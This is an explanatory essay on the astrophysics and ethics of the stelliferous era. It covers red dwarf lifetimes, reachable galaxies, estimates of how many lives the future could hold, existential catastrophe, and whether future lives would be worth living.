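# The value of the stelliferous era: could most of the future hold worthwhile lives, and how hard is that to secure?

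## What is the stelliferous era, and what does it mean to ask about its value?

The stelliferous era is the period of cosmic history in which stars form and burn. It began about a million years after the Big Bang and should end about a hundred trillion years after it, when the smallest stars have used up their fuel and galaxies have no gas left to form new stars. Hardly any of it has passed. Asking about its value means asking how good the rest could be for whoever lives in it, how good it will probably be, and what would have to happen for it to be good.

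The astrophysicists Adams and Laughlin (1996) named the era in *A Dying Universe*. The paper traces the future of stars, galaxies and finally matter itself as far as known physics allows, assuming that the laws of physics stay the same. Because the timescales are so long, they use a logarithmic scale, η = log₁₀ t, where t is the number of years since the Big Bang. Each increase of 1 in η spans a "cosmological decade", ten times as long as the decade before. They use this scale to divide the history of the universe into five eras.

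| Era | Years after the Big Bang | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation-dominated | up to 10^4 | Radiation carries most of the energy in the universe |
| Stelliferous | 10^6 to 10^14 | Nuclear burning in ordinary stars releases most of the energy |
| Degenerate | 10^15 to 10^37 | Most ordinary matter sits in burnt-out or failed stars: white dwarfs, neutron stars, brown dwarfs |
| Black hole | 10^38 to 10^100 | Protons have decayed, and black holes slowly evaporate |
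| Dark | after 10^100 | A thin scatter of photons, neutrinos, electrons and positrons remains |

All the boundaries are approximate, and the later ones also depend on unconfirmed physics, especially proton decay. The end of the stelliferous era depends on more familiar processes, namely how slowly small stars burn and how long the gas supply lasts. Even so, *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, an annotated guide to the literature on the far future, describes the era's duration as "still very, very uncertain".

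*Planck 2018 results. VI. Cosmological parameters* (2018), which uses a satellite's map of the afterglow of the Big Bang, puts the age of the universe at 13.797 billion years, with an error of about 23 million. That is 0.014 per cent of the era's hundred trillion years, equivalent to four days of an eighty-year human life. Adams and Laughlin estimate that about 80 per cent of all the stars ever formed have not yet changed significantly.

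On the logarithmic clock, the era looks just over half finished, since the clock now reads 10.1 on a span that runs from 6 to 14. That clock suits a history of events, because big changes in the universe come further and further apart, but it is the wrong one for counting lives. A population of steady size fits as many lives into the last trillion years as into the first, so for this purpose the era has only just begun.

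The stelliferous era is the period when energy is plentiful, but life need not end when the stars do. Adams and Laughlin find sources of usable energy out to around 10^100 years, though these are weak. For instance, if dark matter consists of particles that can annihilate one another, old white dwarfs would capture some of it and stay slightly warm, each shining about a trillionth as brightly as the Sun.

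### Where the question comes from

Adams and Laughlin deliberately left life out of their survey. Philosophers had already asked what the world would lose if humanity died out early. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity with a war that kills everyone, and held that the second would be many times worse because it would prevent so many later lives. The idea that survival matters because of the number of flourishing future lives is slightly older. Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* traces it to Kavka and Sikora, both writing in 1978. Nick Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003) extended the argument beyond Earth. It estimated how many people the stars of a supercluster of galaxies could support, and concluded that a utilitarian who adds up everyone's wellbeing should put avoiding existential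 catastrophe before everything else. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) combined that picture of the future with the claim that humanity now has the power to destroy its prospects and has not yet learned to handle it.

This literature addresses three questions that are easy to confuse. How many worthwhile lives could the era hold, if someone used its matter and energy well? How many will it hold, given everything that could go wrong or simply come to nothing? And is it harder to reach a future that contains anything of value, or to turn such a future into one of the best? Someone can consistently think that the potential is enormous and the odds are terrible. Two people who agree about the odds can still disagree about which step is harder, and so about what anyone should work on.

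### Worthwhile lives

A worthwhile life is one that is good for the one who lives it, whether human or not. What makes a life good is disputed, and Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) set out the three main theories in *No Easy Eutopia*. According to hedonism, only pleasant and unpleasant conscious experiences make a life go well or badly for someone. According to preference satisfaction, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. According to the objective list theory, some things, such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty, also make a life better in their own right.

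At present the choice among these theories makes little practical difference, because health, money and education tend to make people happier, get them more of what they want and give them more of the goods on an objective list. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that this overlap depends on how the world happens to be, and may not hold for a civilisation able to design new kinds of mind. Their example is a future full of "happiness machines", beings in constant bliss with no autonomy and no growth. On an objective list theory, that future may have lost almost everything of value. A hedonist could regard it as close to ideal, and could see a future of rich lives full of friendship, art and discovery as an immense waste of resources that could have run happiness machines. So two people could agree on every physical fact about the next hundred trillion years and still disagree about how many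 of the lives in it were worth living.

A life that is good for the one who lives it may not make the world better. On the total view in population ethics, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's wellbeing, so every worthwhile life adds something. Critical-level views set a bar somewhat above zero and count only the wellbeing above it, and if a life falls below the bar, they count the shortfall as a loss. On such a view, a future of happy but very short lives could be worse than nothing, even though each life was good for the one who lived it.

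The era's value need not consist only of lives. *On future people, looking back at 21st century longtermism*, an essay that defends a sense of awe at the size of the future, treats the number of human lives as a flawed lower bound, a familiar unit that stands in for goods people today are badly placed to imagine.

### A scale built from gambles

A measure of value therefore has to work for people who disagree about wellbeing and about population. Moorhouse and MacAskill get one by comparing futures with gambles. They assign 0 to extinction, meaning that humanity dies out and nothing of moral worth takes its place. They assign 1 to a best feasible future, meaning one so good that humanity has only a one in ten thousand chance of achieving a better one (the 99.99th percentile).

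To place any other future, call it X, imagine a choice. One option is X for certain. The other is a gamble with a probability p of a best feasible future and a probability 1 − p of extinction. If X is better than extinction but worse than the best, then X wins when p is 0 and the gamble wins when p is 1. Somewhere in between the two options are equally good, and the value of X is the p at which that happens:

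V(X) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

A future is worth 0.1 if it is exactly as good as a 10 per cent chance of a best feasible future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill call any future worth more than 0.5 "mostly-great". Futures worse than extinction have negative values. A future is worth −1 if an even gamble between it and a best feasible future is exactly as good as extinction.

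The construction works only for moral views that meet four conditions, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern laid down for the theory of expected utility:

- any two prospects are comparable;
- if A is better than B and B better than C, then A is better than C;
- when one prospect lies between two others in value, some gamble between those two is exactly as good as it;
- mixing the same third prospect into both sides of a comparison never reverses it.

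Some serious moral views do not meet one of these conditions, usually comparability, and the numbers have no meaning under those views. But using the scale does not require accepting utilitarianism. A person can rank outcomes this way and still believe it is wrong to lie or kill to bring about the best one.

A future can score low on this scale even if everyone in it has a wonderful life, because the score compares that future with the best feasible one. Suppose that twice the resources, used equally well, produce twice the value. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that a civilisation from Earth could affect 20 billion galaxies. An ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would then score one twenty-billionth, provided that nobody else would have put the other galaxies to very good use. Everyone in that society could be as well off as people in the best feasible future, but there would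 be far fewer of them.

They make a similar point with what they call common-sense utopia, a future in which a hundred billion people are alive at any one time, all very happy, free and at peace, with the Earth restored to a natural paradise. In one illustration, they give this future a value of 0.0001 on a moral view with no upper limit to value, and 0.8 on a view with a ceiling. The people and their lives are the same in both cases, but the scores differ because the two views imply different answers to how much better things could have been. In *Better Futures*, the introduction to the series that contains this essay, MacAskill (2025) suggests that the step from today's world to common-sense utopia might be very small compared with the step from there to the best feasible futures.

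It follows that if a future scores 0.1, a gamble with a 20 per cent chance of the best future and an 80 per cent chance of extinction is better than having that future for certain. Many people would call it mad to take this gamble when the alternative is common-sense utopia. They are entitled to reject it, but then they cannot also give common-sense utopia 0.1, because preferring it to the gamble means scoring it above 0.2. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from Forethought, the research group that published the series, reports that on the common-sense view, no future would be good enough to justify giving up common-sense utopia for a 0.1 per cent chance of that future and near-certain extinction otherwise. That judgement is hard to resist, but by itself it shows only that common-sense utopia scores above 0.001, which leaves a wide range of possible scores below 1.

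### Existential catastrophe

Bostrom (2013) gives what is probably the most cited definition of an existential catastrophe: an event in which intelligent life that began on Earth comes to a premature end, or survives but drastically and permanently loses its potential to develop in a desirable way. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains why the definition needs the word "premature". Humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, if only because the universe runs down. A civilisation that flourished for as long as physics allowed and then ended would not have suffered an existential catastrophe.

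According to Forethought, human extinction is neither necessary nor sufficient for an existential catastrophe. It is not necessary because an oppressive regime could use advanced technology to control the world and keep most people in misery for the rest of history. Humanity would survive but lose almost everything worth having. Extinction is not sufficient because *Homo sapiens* could give way to a successor species, equally intelligent and capable of feeling, whose members live well for billions of years. The zero on the value scale therefore requires that nothing of moral worth follows humanity.

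The word "potential" is harder to define. Greaves prefers to measure a loss of potential by how much expected value an event destroys. She rejects the more obvious reading, the value of the best future still possible, using a variant of the permanent regime in which the dictatorship has a 1 per cent chance of falling. A splendid future is still possible, so on that reading humanity's potential is undiminished, which cannot be right. Suppose instead that we measure expected value, and that the future was worth 0.2 in expectation before the takeover, life under the regime is worth 0, and its fall would restore the old prospects. The expected value is now 1 per cent of 0.2, or 0.002, so the takeover has destroyed 99 per cent of the original expected value. How large a loss should count as a catastrophe is partly a matter of choice. Greaves suggests 90 per cent, and thinks 50 per cent would also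 be reasonable.

She also notes that some people doubt premature extinction would be bad, either because they give much higher priority to preventing suffering than to happiness or because of what humans do to animals. Anyone who thinks even the best feasible future would be worse than extinction cannot use the value scale, which assumes that 1 is better than 0.

Forethought describes the expected value of the future using P, the probability that no existential catastrophe happens, and K, the expected value of the future if none does. If a catastrophe would leave nothing of value, the expected value of the future is P × K. For example, if P is 0.5 and K is 0.2, the expected value is 0.1. Securing the future means raising P, while improving it means raising K.

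The formula's accuracy depends on how we interpret "nothing of value". An event that destroys 90 per cent of the expected value of the future may count as an existential catastrophe, but it still leaves a tenth of a vast amount. It is safer to read P as the probability that the future is not valueless, where a valueless future is one worth zero or almost zero on the scale. We still have to choose a cutoff for "almost zero". Setting aside futures worse than extinction, a higher cutoff moves the poorest of the surviving futures into the valueless group, which lowers P and raises K without any change in the world.

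## How long will the stars shine, and how many lives could they support?

A star's lifetime is roughly its fuel divided by the rate at which it burns that fuel. The fuel is proportional to the star's mass, M. The rate of burning shows up as luminosity, L, the total light the star gives out each second, and luminosity climbs steeply with mass. For stars not too different from the Sun, L grows roughly as M^3.5. So:

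lifetime ∝ M / L ∝ M / M^3.5 = M^−2.5

The Sun's lifetime is about 10 billion years. A red dwarf (a small, dim star) might have a tenth of the Sun's mass. It has a tenth of the fuel but burns it about 3,000 times more slowly, so the rule gives it a lifetime of 10^10 × 0.1^−2.5 years, or about 3.2 trillion years.

The true figure is longer, because the rule assumes that every star burns the same share of its hydrogen. The Sun fuses hydrogen only in a core that does not mix with the layers above, so it uses roughly a tenth of its supply during its main lifetime. A star with less than about a quarter of the Sun's mass mixes from centre to surface and burns nearly all of its hydrogen. Gregory Laughlin, Peter Bodenheimer and Fred Adams calculated the whole life of such stars in work that *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology* lists as the first detailed modelling of its kind. In *Relative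 Likelihood for Life as a Function of Cosmic Time*, Loeb, Batista and Sloan (2016) use a lifetime formula whose exponent varies with mass: 2.5 near the Sun's mass, 3.5 for intermediate masses and 2.1 for the smallest stars.

| Mass (Sun = 1) | Lifetime by the simple rule | Lifetime by the formula of Loeb and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 billion years | 10 billion years |
| 0.5 | 57 billion years | 86 billion years |
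| 0.25 | 320 billion years | 970 billion years |
| 0.1 | 3.2 trillion years | 6.7 trillion years |
| 0.08 | 5.5 trillion years | 10.7 trillion years |

The last row shows the smallest star that can burn hydrogen. Adams and Laughlin summarise what detailed models predict for it. The star starts with about a ten-thousandth of the Sun's luminosity and brightens very slowly. After some 4 trillion years, a rare form of helium makes up 16 per cent of its mass. Later the star contracts, burns the rare helium too, and becomes ten times brighter. At about 11 trillion years it is 90 per cent ordinary helium. It then runs out of hydrogen fairly quickly and cools into a white dwarf without swelling into a red giant.

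### When the last stars form

The era's length also depends on how long galaxies go on making stars. A typical spiral galaxy holds enough gas for another 5 to 15 billion years of star formation at the present rate. The rate will fall as the gas runs down, however. If it stays proportional to the gas that remains, the time needed to go from an initial mass of gas M₀ to a final mass M₁ is

t = τ × ln(M₀ / M₁)

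where τ is that 5 to 15 billion years. Adams and Laughlin take the extreme case of a galaxy that starts with gas worth ten billion Suns and uses it down to the last one. The logarithm is then 23, and t is 120 to 350 billion years. Dying stars return some of their gas, which stretches the time three- or fourfold, and gas falling in from outside might at most double it. If star formation slows faster than the gas runs down, the supply lasts longer still. With all this they put the end of normal star formation somewhere between 1 and 100 trillion years.

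The familiar figure of a hundred trillion years is therefore the top of a wide range. Adams and Laughlin also note that the era could end much earlier, because star formation may stop altogether once the gas gets too thin. Loeb and colleagues expect star formation to fade exponentially over about 50 billion years, partly because the expansion of space will cut galaxies off from fresh gas. On their account, hardly any stars form after the first few hundred billion years, and the era ends at around 10 trillion years, when the smallest existing stars burn out. This tenfold difference is large, but it makes little difference to the claim that the era has barely begun, because even on the shorter estimate only 0.14 per cent of it has passed.

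Nearly all of the rest belongs to red dwarfs. According to the table, every star that exists today with more than a quarter of the Sun's mass will have died within a trillion years. That leaves only smaller stars and a few that form later for the last 90 per cent of a ten-trillion-year era, or the last 99 per cent of a hundred-trillion-year one. But red dwarfs are the most common stars and they brighten with age, and Adams and Laughlin calculate that a galaxy like the Milky Way will still shine with the light of about ten billion Suns when the universe is a trillion years old. As heavy elements build up in the gas that forms stars, objects with half the mass of today's smallest star might be able to burn hydrogen. They would have thick clouds of ice, surfaces near the freezing point of water, and less than a thousandth of the light of the dimmest stars now shining.

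### Could anyone live beside a red dwarf?

A planet can have liquid water on its surface only if it orbits at the right distance from its star. Starlight weakens with the square of distance, so a planet of a star with a ten-thousandth of the Sun's luminosity must orbit a hundred times closer than Earth does. Young red dwarfs flare violently and give off strong ultraviolet light, which could strip the atmosphere from a planet that close.

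Loeb and colleagues asked when life is most likely to appear if red dwarfs turn out to be suitable for it. For each moment in cosmic history, they calculated the number of stars shining from the rate at which stars form, the mix of masses and the lifetime of each mass. They then multiplied this number by the chance that a star has an Earth-sized planet in its habitable zone and the chance that life arises there. Data from the Kepler space telescope put the chance of such a planet at around 6 per cent for stars like the Sun and 24 per cent for red dwarfs, with wide errors. They assumed that each chance was the same for every star, and admit that they made this choice in ignorance.

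On those assumptions, the likelihood of life peaks around 10 trillion years from now, beside the smallest stars. Measured on a logarithmic time scale, the peak is about a thousand times higher than the value for the Sun today. If only stars of about the Sun's mass can host life, the likelihood peaks now. *Why do we find ourselves around a yellow star* (2017) uses a cruder model with three classes of star, which last 10 billion, 100 billion and 10 trillion years. It similarly finds that an observer is over a hundred times more likely to live beside a red dwarf in the future than beside a star like ours.

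Yet we live beside a yellow star, very early in the stelliferous era. Either humanity is a rare exception, at about the one-in-a-thousand level by Loeb and colleagues' calculation, or red dwarfs are bad places for life to begin. Loeb and colleagues leave both possibilities open, and one inhabited planet is too little evidence to choose between them. Telescopes could provide more evidence by looking for oxygen together with methane in the atmospheres of planets around small stars. The James Webb Space Telescope has found no thick atmosphere on the two innermost planets of TRAPPIST-1, a red dwarf about 40 light years away, but both are too hot for liquid water, so the result is only weak evidence about cooler planets further out.

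The calculation covers only life that starts on its own, so it matters less for the number of lives the era could hold than it may seem. A civilisation from elsewhere could bring its own air to a red dwarf's planets, or build habitats in orbit and use the star as a dim but steady and very long-lasting source of energy. If red dwarfs are barren, though, most of the era will stay empty unless someone goes there, so the number of worthwhile lives will depend much more on whether a civilisation spreads.

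### Whether the universe will last that long

Everything so far assumes that galaxies stay in one piece for trillions of years, and in the standard model of cosmology they do. The expansion of space is speeding up because of dark energy, an unknown form of energy that fills space evenly. But gravity still holds each galaxy together, and the expansion doesn't affect how its stars burn.

The standard model treats dark energy as constant, which may be wrong. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) sorts the alternatives by a number called w, the pressure of dark energy divided by its energy density. Constant dark energy has w = −1. If w is between −1 and −1/3, expansion still accelerates and the outlook is much the same. If w stays below −1, expansion eventually tears apart galaxies, planets and finally atoms, perhaps long before the stars go out. If w is above −1/3, expansion stops accelerating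 and there is no limit on which galaxies a traveller could reach. When Ord was writing, measurements put w within about 10 per cent of −1.

In 2024 and 2025, the team behind the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, which maps galaxies from a telescope in Arizona, reported that its data, combined with other observations, fit a weakening dark energy better than a constant one. The evidence fell short of the standard physicists normally require to claim a discovery.

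Dark energy that only faded would help travellers, but if it became negative it would pull space back together. In some models of this kind, the universe collapses within a few tens of billions of years. If it collapsed 20 billion years from now, the Sun would already be dead, but a red dwarf a tenth as massive would have used only 0.3 per cent of its life, and almost all of the era of starlight would be lost. Collapse remains speculative, because evidence that dark energy is weakening would not show that it will ever turn negative. It still deserves some probability, and any estimate that multiplies by trillions of years should include a discount for it.

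### How much of the universe is within reach

If dark energy is constant, there is a hard limit on how far anyone can go. Ord works it out in comoving distance, which means distance with the expansion of space divided out, so that far-off galaxies keep roughly fixed positions. A ray of light that set off at the Big Bang would cover 62.9 billion light years of comoving distance if it travelled for ever. By now it has covered 46.4 billion. Light that leaves the Earth today can cover only the remainder:

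62.9 − 46.4 = 16.5 billion light years

A sphere of that radius holds the 20 billion galaxies of the earlier estimate, with between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. It contains less than 5 per cent of the galaxies astronomers can currently observe. We can see the rest only because their light left them long ago, and nothing sent from here will ever reach them.

The same calculation gives the fraction of galaxies lost by waiting. Each year of delay shortens the reachable radius of 16.5 billion light years by one light year. Volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, so the fraction lost each year is 3 divided by 16.5 billion, or about one in 5.5 billion. Ord rounds this to one in 5 billion and calculates the losses from longer delays.

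| Delay before setting out | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 0.02 per cent |
| 100 million years | 2 per cent |
| 1 billion years | 20 per cent |
| 10 billion years | 80 per cent |
| 150 billion years | all except about 55 galaxies |

Each year of delay in setting out puts about three more galaxies out of reach, but losing 1 per cent of the reachable galaxies takes about 50 million years. Ord points out that a year's delay makes up for the galaxies lost if it raises the chance of surviving to launch, the speed of the ships, or the quality of what people do on arrival by one part in 5 billion. After roughly 150 billion years, the expansion of space will have carried every other group of galaxies out of range, and whoever lives in ours will have only the Milky Way, Andromeda and a few dozen smaller neighbours, which will eventually merge.

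No ship can travel as fast as light. One that averages a tenth of light speed gets a tenth as far as light would, and so reaches a thousandth of the volume, or around 20 million galaxies. Maintaining that average is hard because the expansion of space gradually slows a coasting ship, so Ord suggests breaking the journey into stages and accelerating again at each one. A ship travelling below about 0.2 per cent of light speed might not escape the Milky Way.

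Most of the travelling would happen very early in the era. At light speed, settlers would reach half of the reachable galaxies in less than 30 billion years and 99 per cent in less than 100 billion, while stars were still burning.

Whether anyone could make these journeys depends on engineering. A craft would have to survive millions of years between galaxies, slow down on arrival and still be able to start a settlement, which Ord thinks would be particularly difficult for flesh-and-blood humans. The best-known optimistic treatment is "Eternity in six hours" (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013). The title refers to how little of the Sun's output they thought a launch towards every reachable galaxy would need. Their scheme relies on small machines that copy themselves on arrival. *How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry, 2021) cites the paper as showing that intergalactic travel needs no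 exotic physics, and sensibly adds that such theory should count for less than the practical evidence for interstellar flight, which includes the two Voyager probes that have already left the Solar System. Nobody has built a self-copying machine of the required sort, so the 20 billion galaxies are best treated as an upper limit.

### Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) is the source of the numbers that most later writers start from. It estimates how many lives go unlived for every century that passes before a civilisation settles the Virgo Supercluster, the large collection of galaxies that includes our own. It does not estimate how many people will live. Its estimate for digital lives, meaning human minds running on computers, uses these inputs.

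| Step | Figure | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Stars in the supercluster | 10^13 | The count is roughly right, and no other civilisation has taken them |
| Computing power per star | 10^42 operations a second | Someone can build planet-sized computers with molecular machinery and run them on starlight |
| Power needed for one mind | 10^17 operations a second | The brain does no more than this, its simulated surroundings cost little extra, and a simulated mind really has experiences |
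| Length of a life | about 100 years | Digital people live about as long as we do, by their own clocks and by ours |

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives 10^13 × 10^42 / 10^17 = 10^38 minds at once, and so 10^38 lives a century. A century has about 3 billion seconds, so this is roughly 3 × 10^28 lives a second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10^29.

Bostrom gives a second version for readers who doubt that a computer could host a person. Suppose that an average star could support 10^10 biological humans, slightly more than the number alive today. The supercluster could then hold 10^13 × 10^10 = 10^23 people at a time, and each second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives. This version drops the two most contentious assumptions, about computers and about consciousness. It still assumes that an ordinary star can support an Earth's worth of people, which would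 require purpose-built habitats because most stars are red dwarfs. Both versions also assume that the lives would be worth living. Bostrom calls this a weak assumption because people commonly think most present lives already are.

The two results differ by a factor of 10^15, but he says that the exact numbers do not matter so long as they are huge. That is fair for his purpose, because his conclusion depends on a ratio in which the number of lives per star cancels out. If galaxies remain usable for billions of years, a delay of 10 million years loses at most about 1 per cent of the total, so cutting the risk of never settling the stars by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. With Ord's figures for lost galaxies, it is worth a delay of closer to 50 million years.

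The size of the numbers matters more when someone compares the far future with the present, or multiplies a vast number of lives by a tiny probability. The result then depends on whether simulated people count as people, because the larger figure holds only if they do.

### From what could exist to what to expect

Newberry tries to estimate how many lives to expect, which Bostrom did not attempt. He uses scenarios of increasing size, and in each one he multiplies a duration by the number of people alive at any one time.

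The smallest scenario keeps humanity on Earth. Fossil evidence suggests that mammal species last between 1 and 10 million years, and the age of our own species implies that it would probably survive at least another 87,000 years if natural disasters were the only threat. Newberry assumes a million years. Humans might destroy themselves much sooner, but he argues that this would shorten the estimate by at most a million years, whereas learning to control the risks could add hundreds of millions, so a million is cautious on balance. That argument works only for someone who thinks lasting safety is reasonably likely. If the population holds steady at 11 billion and each person lives a century, about 10^14 people would live on Earth in the future, a thousand times as many as have lived so far.

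In the next scenario, people fill the Solar System. The Sun puts out about two billion times as much power as the Earth intercepts, so if sunlight is what limits population, the Solar System could support two billion times 11 billion people, or 2 × 10^19. Over an average of 2.5 billion years, that comes to about 10^27 lives.

For the Milky Way, Newberry multiplies the Solar System's capacity, 2 × 10^19 people, by the number of stars and reports 10^25 people at a time, and about 10^35 lives in all. But the galaxy has at least 10^11 stars, so the product should be at least 2 × 10^30 people at a time, more than a hundred thousand times what he reports. The error carries over to his figure for the whole reachable universe, 10^46 lives. That figure also assumes a duration of 50 trillion years, which he says is the same as for the Milky Way, though he earlier used 2.5 trillion.

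He also considers a very sceptical reader, who gives the Solar System one chance in ten thousand, rules out anything larger and expects almost no digital people. His table lists 10^28 expected lives for this reader, but the stated inputs give about 10^23, since 10^27 divided by ten thousand is 10^23 and the digital share adds almost nothing.

Newberry warns that his paper is a working draft and probably contains errors, but the argument mostly survives them. Even the sceptic, who has very little faith in space travel, arrives at 10^23 lives, a trillion times the number of people who have ever lived. No particular exponent deserves confidence, however. Newberry assumes that a digital life needs a billionth of the resources of a biological one, a ratio of 10^9. He also quotes two totals from Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, 10^35 biological lives or 10^58 digital ones, which would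 make the ratio 10^23. Because the estimates differ by fourteen orders of magnitude on this single input, they show that the future could be very large but establish little else.

### Fuel sets the limit

A deeper problem with multiplying capacity by trillions of years is that a star's fuel limits the total energy it can give out. The estimate for the Milky Way treats each star as a Sun that keeps shining at its present strength for 2.5 trillion years, but the Sun will last 10 billion. The estimate therefore assigns every star 250 times as much energy as the Sun will radiate in its whole life. Small stars do last for trillions of years, because they are dim. Under the simple rule at the start of this section, luminosity is proportional to M^3.5 and lifetime to M^−2.5, so the total energy a star gives out is proportional to M^3.5 × M^−2.5 = M. A red dwarf with a tenth of the Sun's mass would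 last hundreds of times as long as the Sun but give out a tenth as much energy. Because its material is thoroughly mixed, it gives out more than the rule predicts, perhaps as much as the Sun.

If energy is what limits population, the number of lives is

N = E / (p × ℓ)

where E is the total usable energy, p the power each person needs and ℓ the length of a life. The duration of the era does not appear. A civilisation could support a large population for a short time or a small one for a long time, and the total would be the same.

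The Sun radiates 4 × 10^26 watts, or about 1.3 × 10^44 joules over 10 billion years. Newberry divides all the sunlight that reaches the Earth among 11 billion people, which in effect allows each person 18 million watts. At that rate, a hundred-year life uses 5.7 × 10^16 joules, and the Sun's light could support about 2 × 10^27 lives. The Milky Way has at least 10^11 stars, with an average of half the Sun's mass, so its starlight would support about 10^38 lives. That is well above the number he published and well below the 5 × 10^40 that his method gives without the slip.

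Eighteen million watts is far more power than one person needs. A human body runs on about 100 watts. Farming, industry and heating need much more than that, but a frugal civilisation could plausibly support thousands of times as many people on the same power. The uncertainty about how many lives are possible comes mostly from p and from whether some kinds of mind need very little power, and hardly at all from the lifetime of red dwarfs.

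E is uncertain too, because matter can yield far more energy than stars release as light. Ord notes that stars will radiate less than 0.1 per cent of their mass. Gas that spirals into a black hole gives up 5.7 per cent of its mass as light. A civilisation able to exploit that would see a burning star as a waste of fuel, and might take stars apart and store the hydrogen for later use. Pulling the Sun apart against its own gravity would take less than 1 per cent of the energy it will radiate over its life, although nobody knows how to do it. However, about 98 per cent of all matter is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or gas spread so thinly between the galaxies that it may not be worth collecting.

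Two earlier worries now look smaller. The first is Bostrom's opening concern that starlight is going to waste. As Ord observes, the starlight that escapes before anyone arrives is a minor loss if most of the usable energy is still locked up in matter. The second is that the universe might collapse early. A collapse in twenty billion years would leave only a tiny part of the era, but a civilisation that controlled its own fuel could burn it faster and fit in many of the same lives. It would still lose whatever fuel it could not reach or burn in time.

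### After the stars

Stored fuel would also outlast the era. Very little natural light will remain once the stars are gone. According to Adams and Laughlin, the Milky Way will be left with around 10^11 brown dwarfs, each too small to burn hydrogen. Occasionally two will collide and merge into an object large enough to ignite. By their figures, this would happen about once every hundred billion years. If each collision made a star that lasted up to 10 trillion years, about a hundred would be shining at any one time.

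Freeman Dyson argued in 1979 that a fixed store of energy might sustain thinking life forever. He supposed that a living thing could run colder and colder, with its speed of thought falling in proportion to its temperature T and its rate of energy use in proportion to T². If the temperature drops as 1/t, where t is time, the total amount of thinking is the sum of 1/t over all future time, which grows without limit, while the total energy used is the sum of 1/t², which is finite. A cold body also has trouble getting rid of its waste heat, so Dyson added longer and longer periods of hibernation, with a slower fall in temperature to match.

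Dyson's plan fails if the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating. If dark energy is constant, the universe never cools below about 10^−30 degrees above absolute zero, because the horizon around every observer gives off faint radiation. The horizon also limits the size of any structure, and Ord notes that schemes for endless life need structures that grow without bound. In *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, Krauss and Starkman (2000) conclude that eternal life made of matter is implausible in any universe, however dark energy behaves. They concede that strong gravity might make it possible to avoid these limits, and that the death of the stars is a much more pressing problem. Ord is a little more hopeful if w is above −1/3, in which case he thinks Dyson's plan "may just be possible".

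A finite version of the idea has had more influence. Landauer's principle, a result in the physics of computing, sets the least energy that a computer must spend to erase one bit of information:

E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy, and T is the temperature of the surroundings. Halving the temperature lets the same fuel erase twice as many bits. Sandberg, Armstrong and Milan Ćirković therefore proposed in 2017 that an advanced civilisation might gather its resources and then sleep until the universe is cold. They called this the aestivation hypothesis, after the summer sleep of some animals. The afterglow of the Big Bang now keeps space at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. According to a calculation Ord gives, space will be a trillion times colder in 500 billion years and will reach its minimum temperature after about 1.4 trillion. Waiting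 could increase the amount of computation by a factor of around 10^30, and for digital people more computation could mean more life. Distant galaxies would then add very little, because they would have to compute while space was still warm in order to send their results home before expansion cut them off. A billion of them might achieve only as much as a single galaxy that waited.

Ord treats the factor as an upper bound, since hardware may never work at such low temperatures. The stars are another obstacle, because the wait would end 1.4 trillion years from now, when red dwarfs will still be burning. Adams and Laughlin find that after several trillion years, starlight and other local sources will far outshine the afterglow of the Big Bang. Reaching the lowest temperatures would therefore require leaving the galaxy, putting out its stars or waiting for them to die.

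Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel published a more basic objection in 2019. Erasing a bit moves disorder out of the computer and into something else. The aestivation argument assumes that only the background radiation can take it, but any system that is not yet fully disordered can take some, and today's universe is full of such systems. They can absorb one bit of disorder for each bit erased, and this ratio does not improve as the universe cools. If Bennett, Hanson and Riedel are right, and their argument is the more careful of the two, waiting no longer brings a gain of 10^30. A civilisation could then start computing at once without giving up any of its potential, and the number of lives it could support would depend on how much order it had gathered and how sparingly it used that order.

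## Would those lives be worth living?

Bostrom and Newberry count every future life as a gain. But if the average life is bad for whoever lives it, multiplying by the number of lives gives an enormous amount of misery, and a bigger future is worse. Bostrom thought it safe to assume that the lives would be good. Derek Parfit was less sure. In *On What Matters* (2011), he asked whether the good in all of history, including the future, would outweigh the bad, and leaned towards yes because our descendants might make the future very good. Mogensen points out that this possibility falls far short of showing that they will.

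Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, argue that the future is probably good on balance. They add up welfare on the total view and concentrate on futures in which humans or their successors settle space, because those futures contain nearly all the expected lives. They first ask what today's world would be worth if it spread unchanged to other planets, then what agents far more powerful than us would do. At this stage they assume that the universe stays empty if humanity dies out, which may be false.

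### A larger copy of today's world

In a global survey that Mogensen cites, 84 per cent of people said they were very or quite happy, including 32 per cent who said they were very happy. Suicide is also fairly rare. Brauner and Grosse-Holz admit that neither fact proves much, because people tend to be optimistic when they report on their own lives, and someone with a bad life may go on living for their family's sake or because they fear dying. They still judge that human welfare is positive overall.

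But animals greatly outnumber humans. For every person alive there are three or four farmed land animals, about 13 farmed fish, some 10,000 wild vertebrates, and between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that 93 per cent of farmed animals live on factory farms, and think that the average life there is probably not worth living. The lives of wild animals are harder to judge. Many small species produce huge numbers of young, nearly all of which die soon after birth, often painfully. If all those short lives count, nature may contain more suffering than happiness, though the evidence is far from conclusive.

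The total therefore depends on how much a beetle counts compared with a person. Brauner and Grosse-Holz built a model to test this. They first weighted each animal's welfare by its number of neurons, so that a creature with a millionth of a human's neurons counted a millionth as much. Spreading today's world through space then came out good, because happy humans dominated the sum. When they used the square root instead, the same creature counted a thousandth as much as a human, and the result was bad because suffering wild animals dominated. Nobody knows whether either rule is right, and changing some of the model's other uncertain inputs could also reverse the result.

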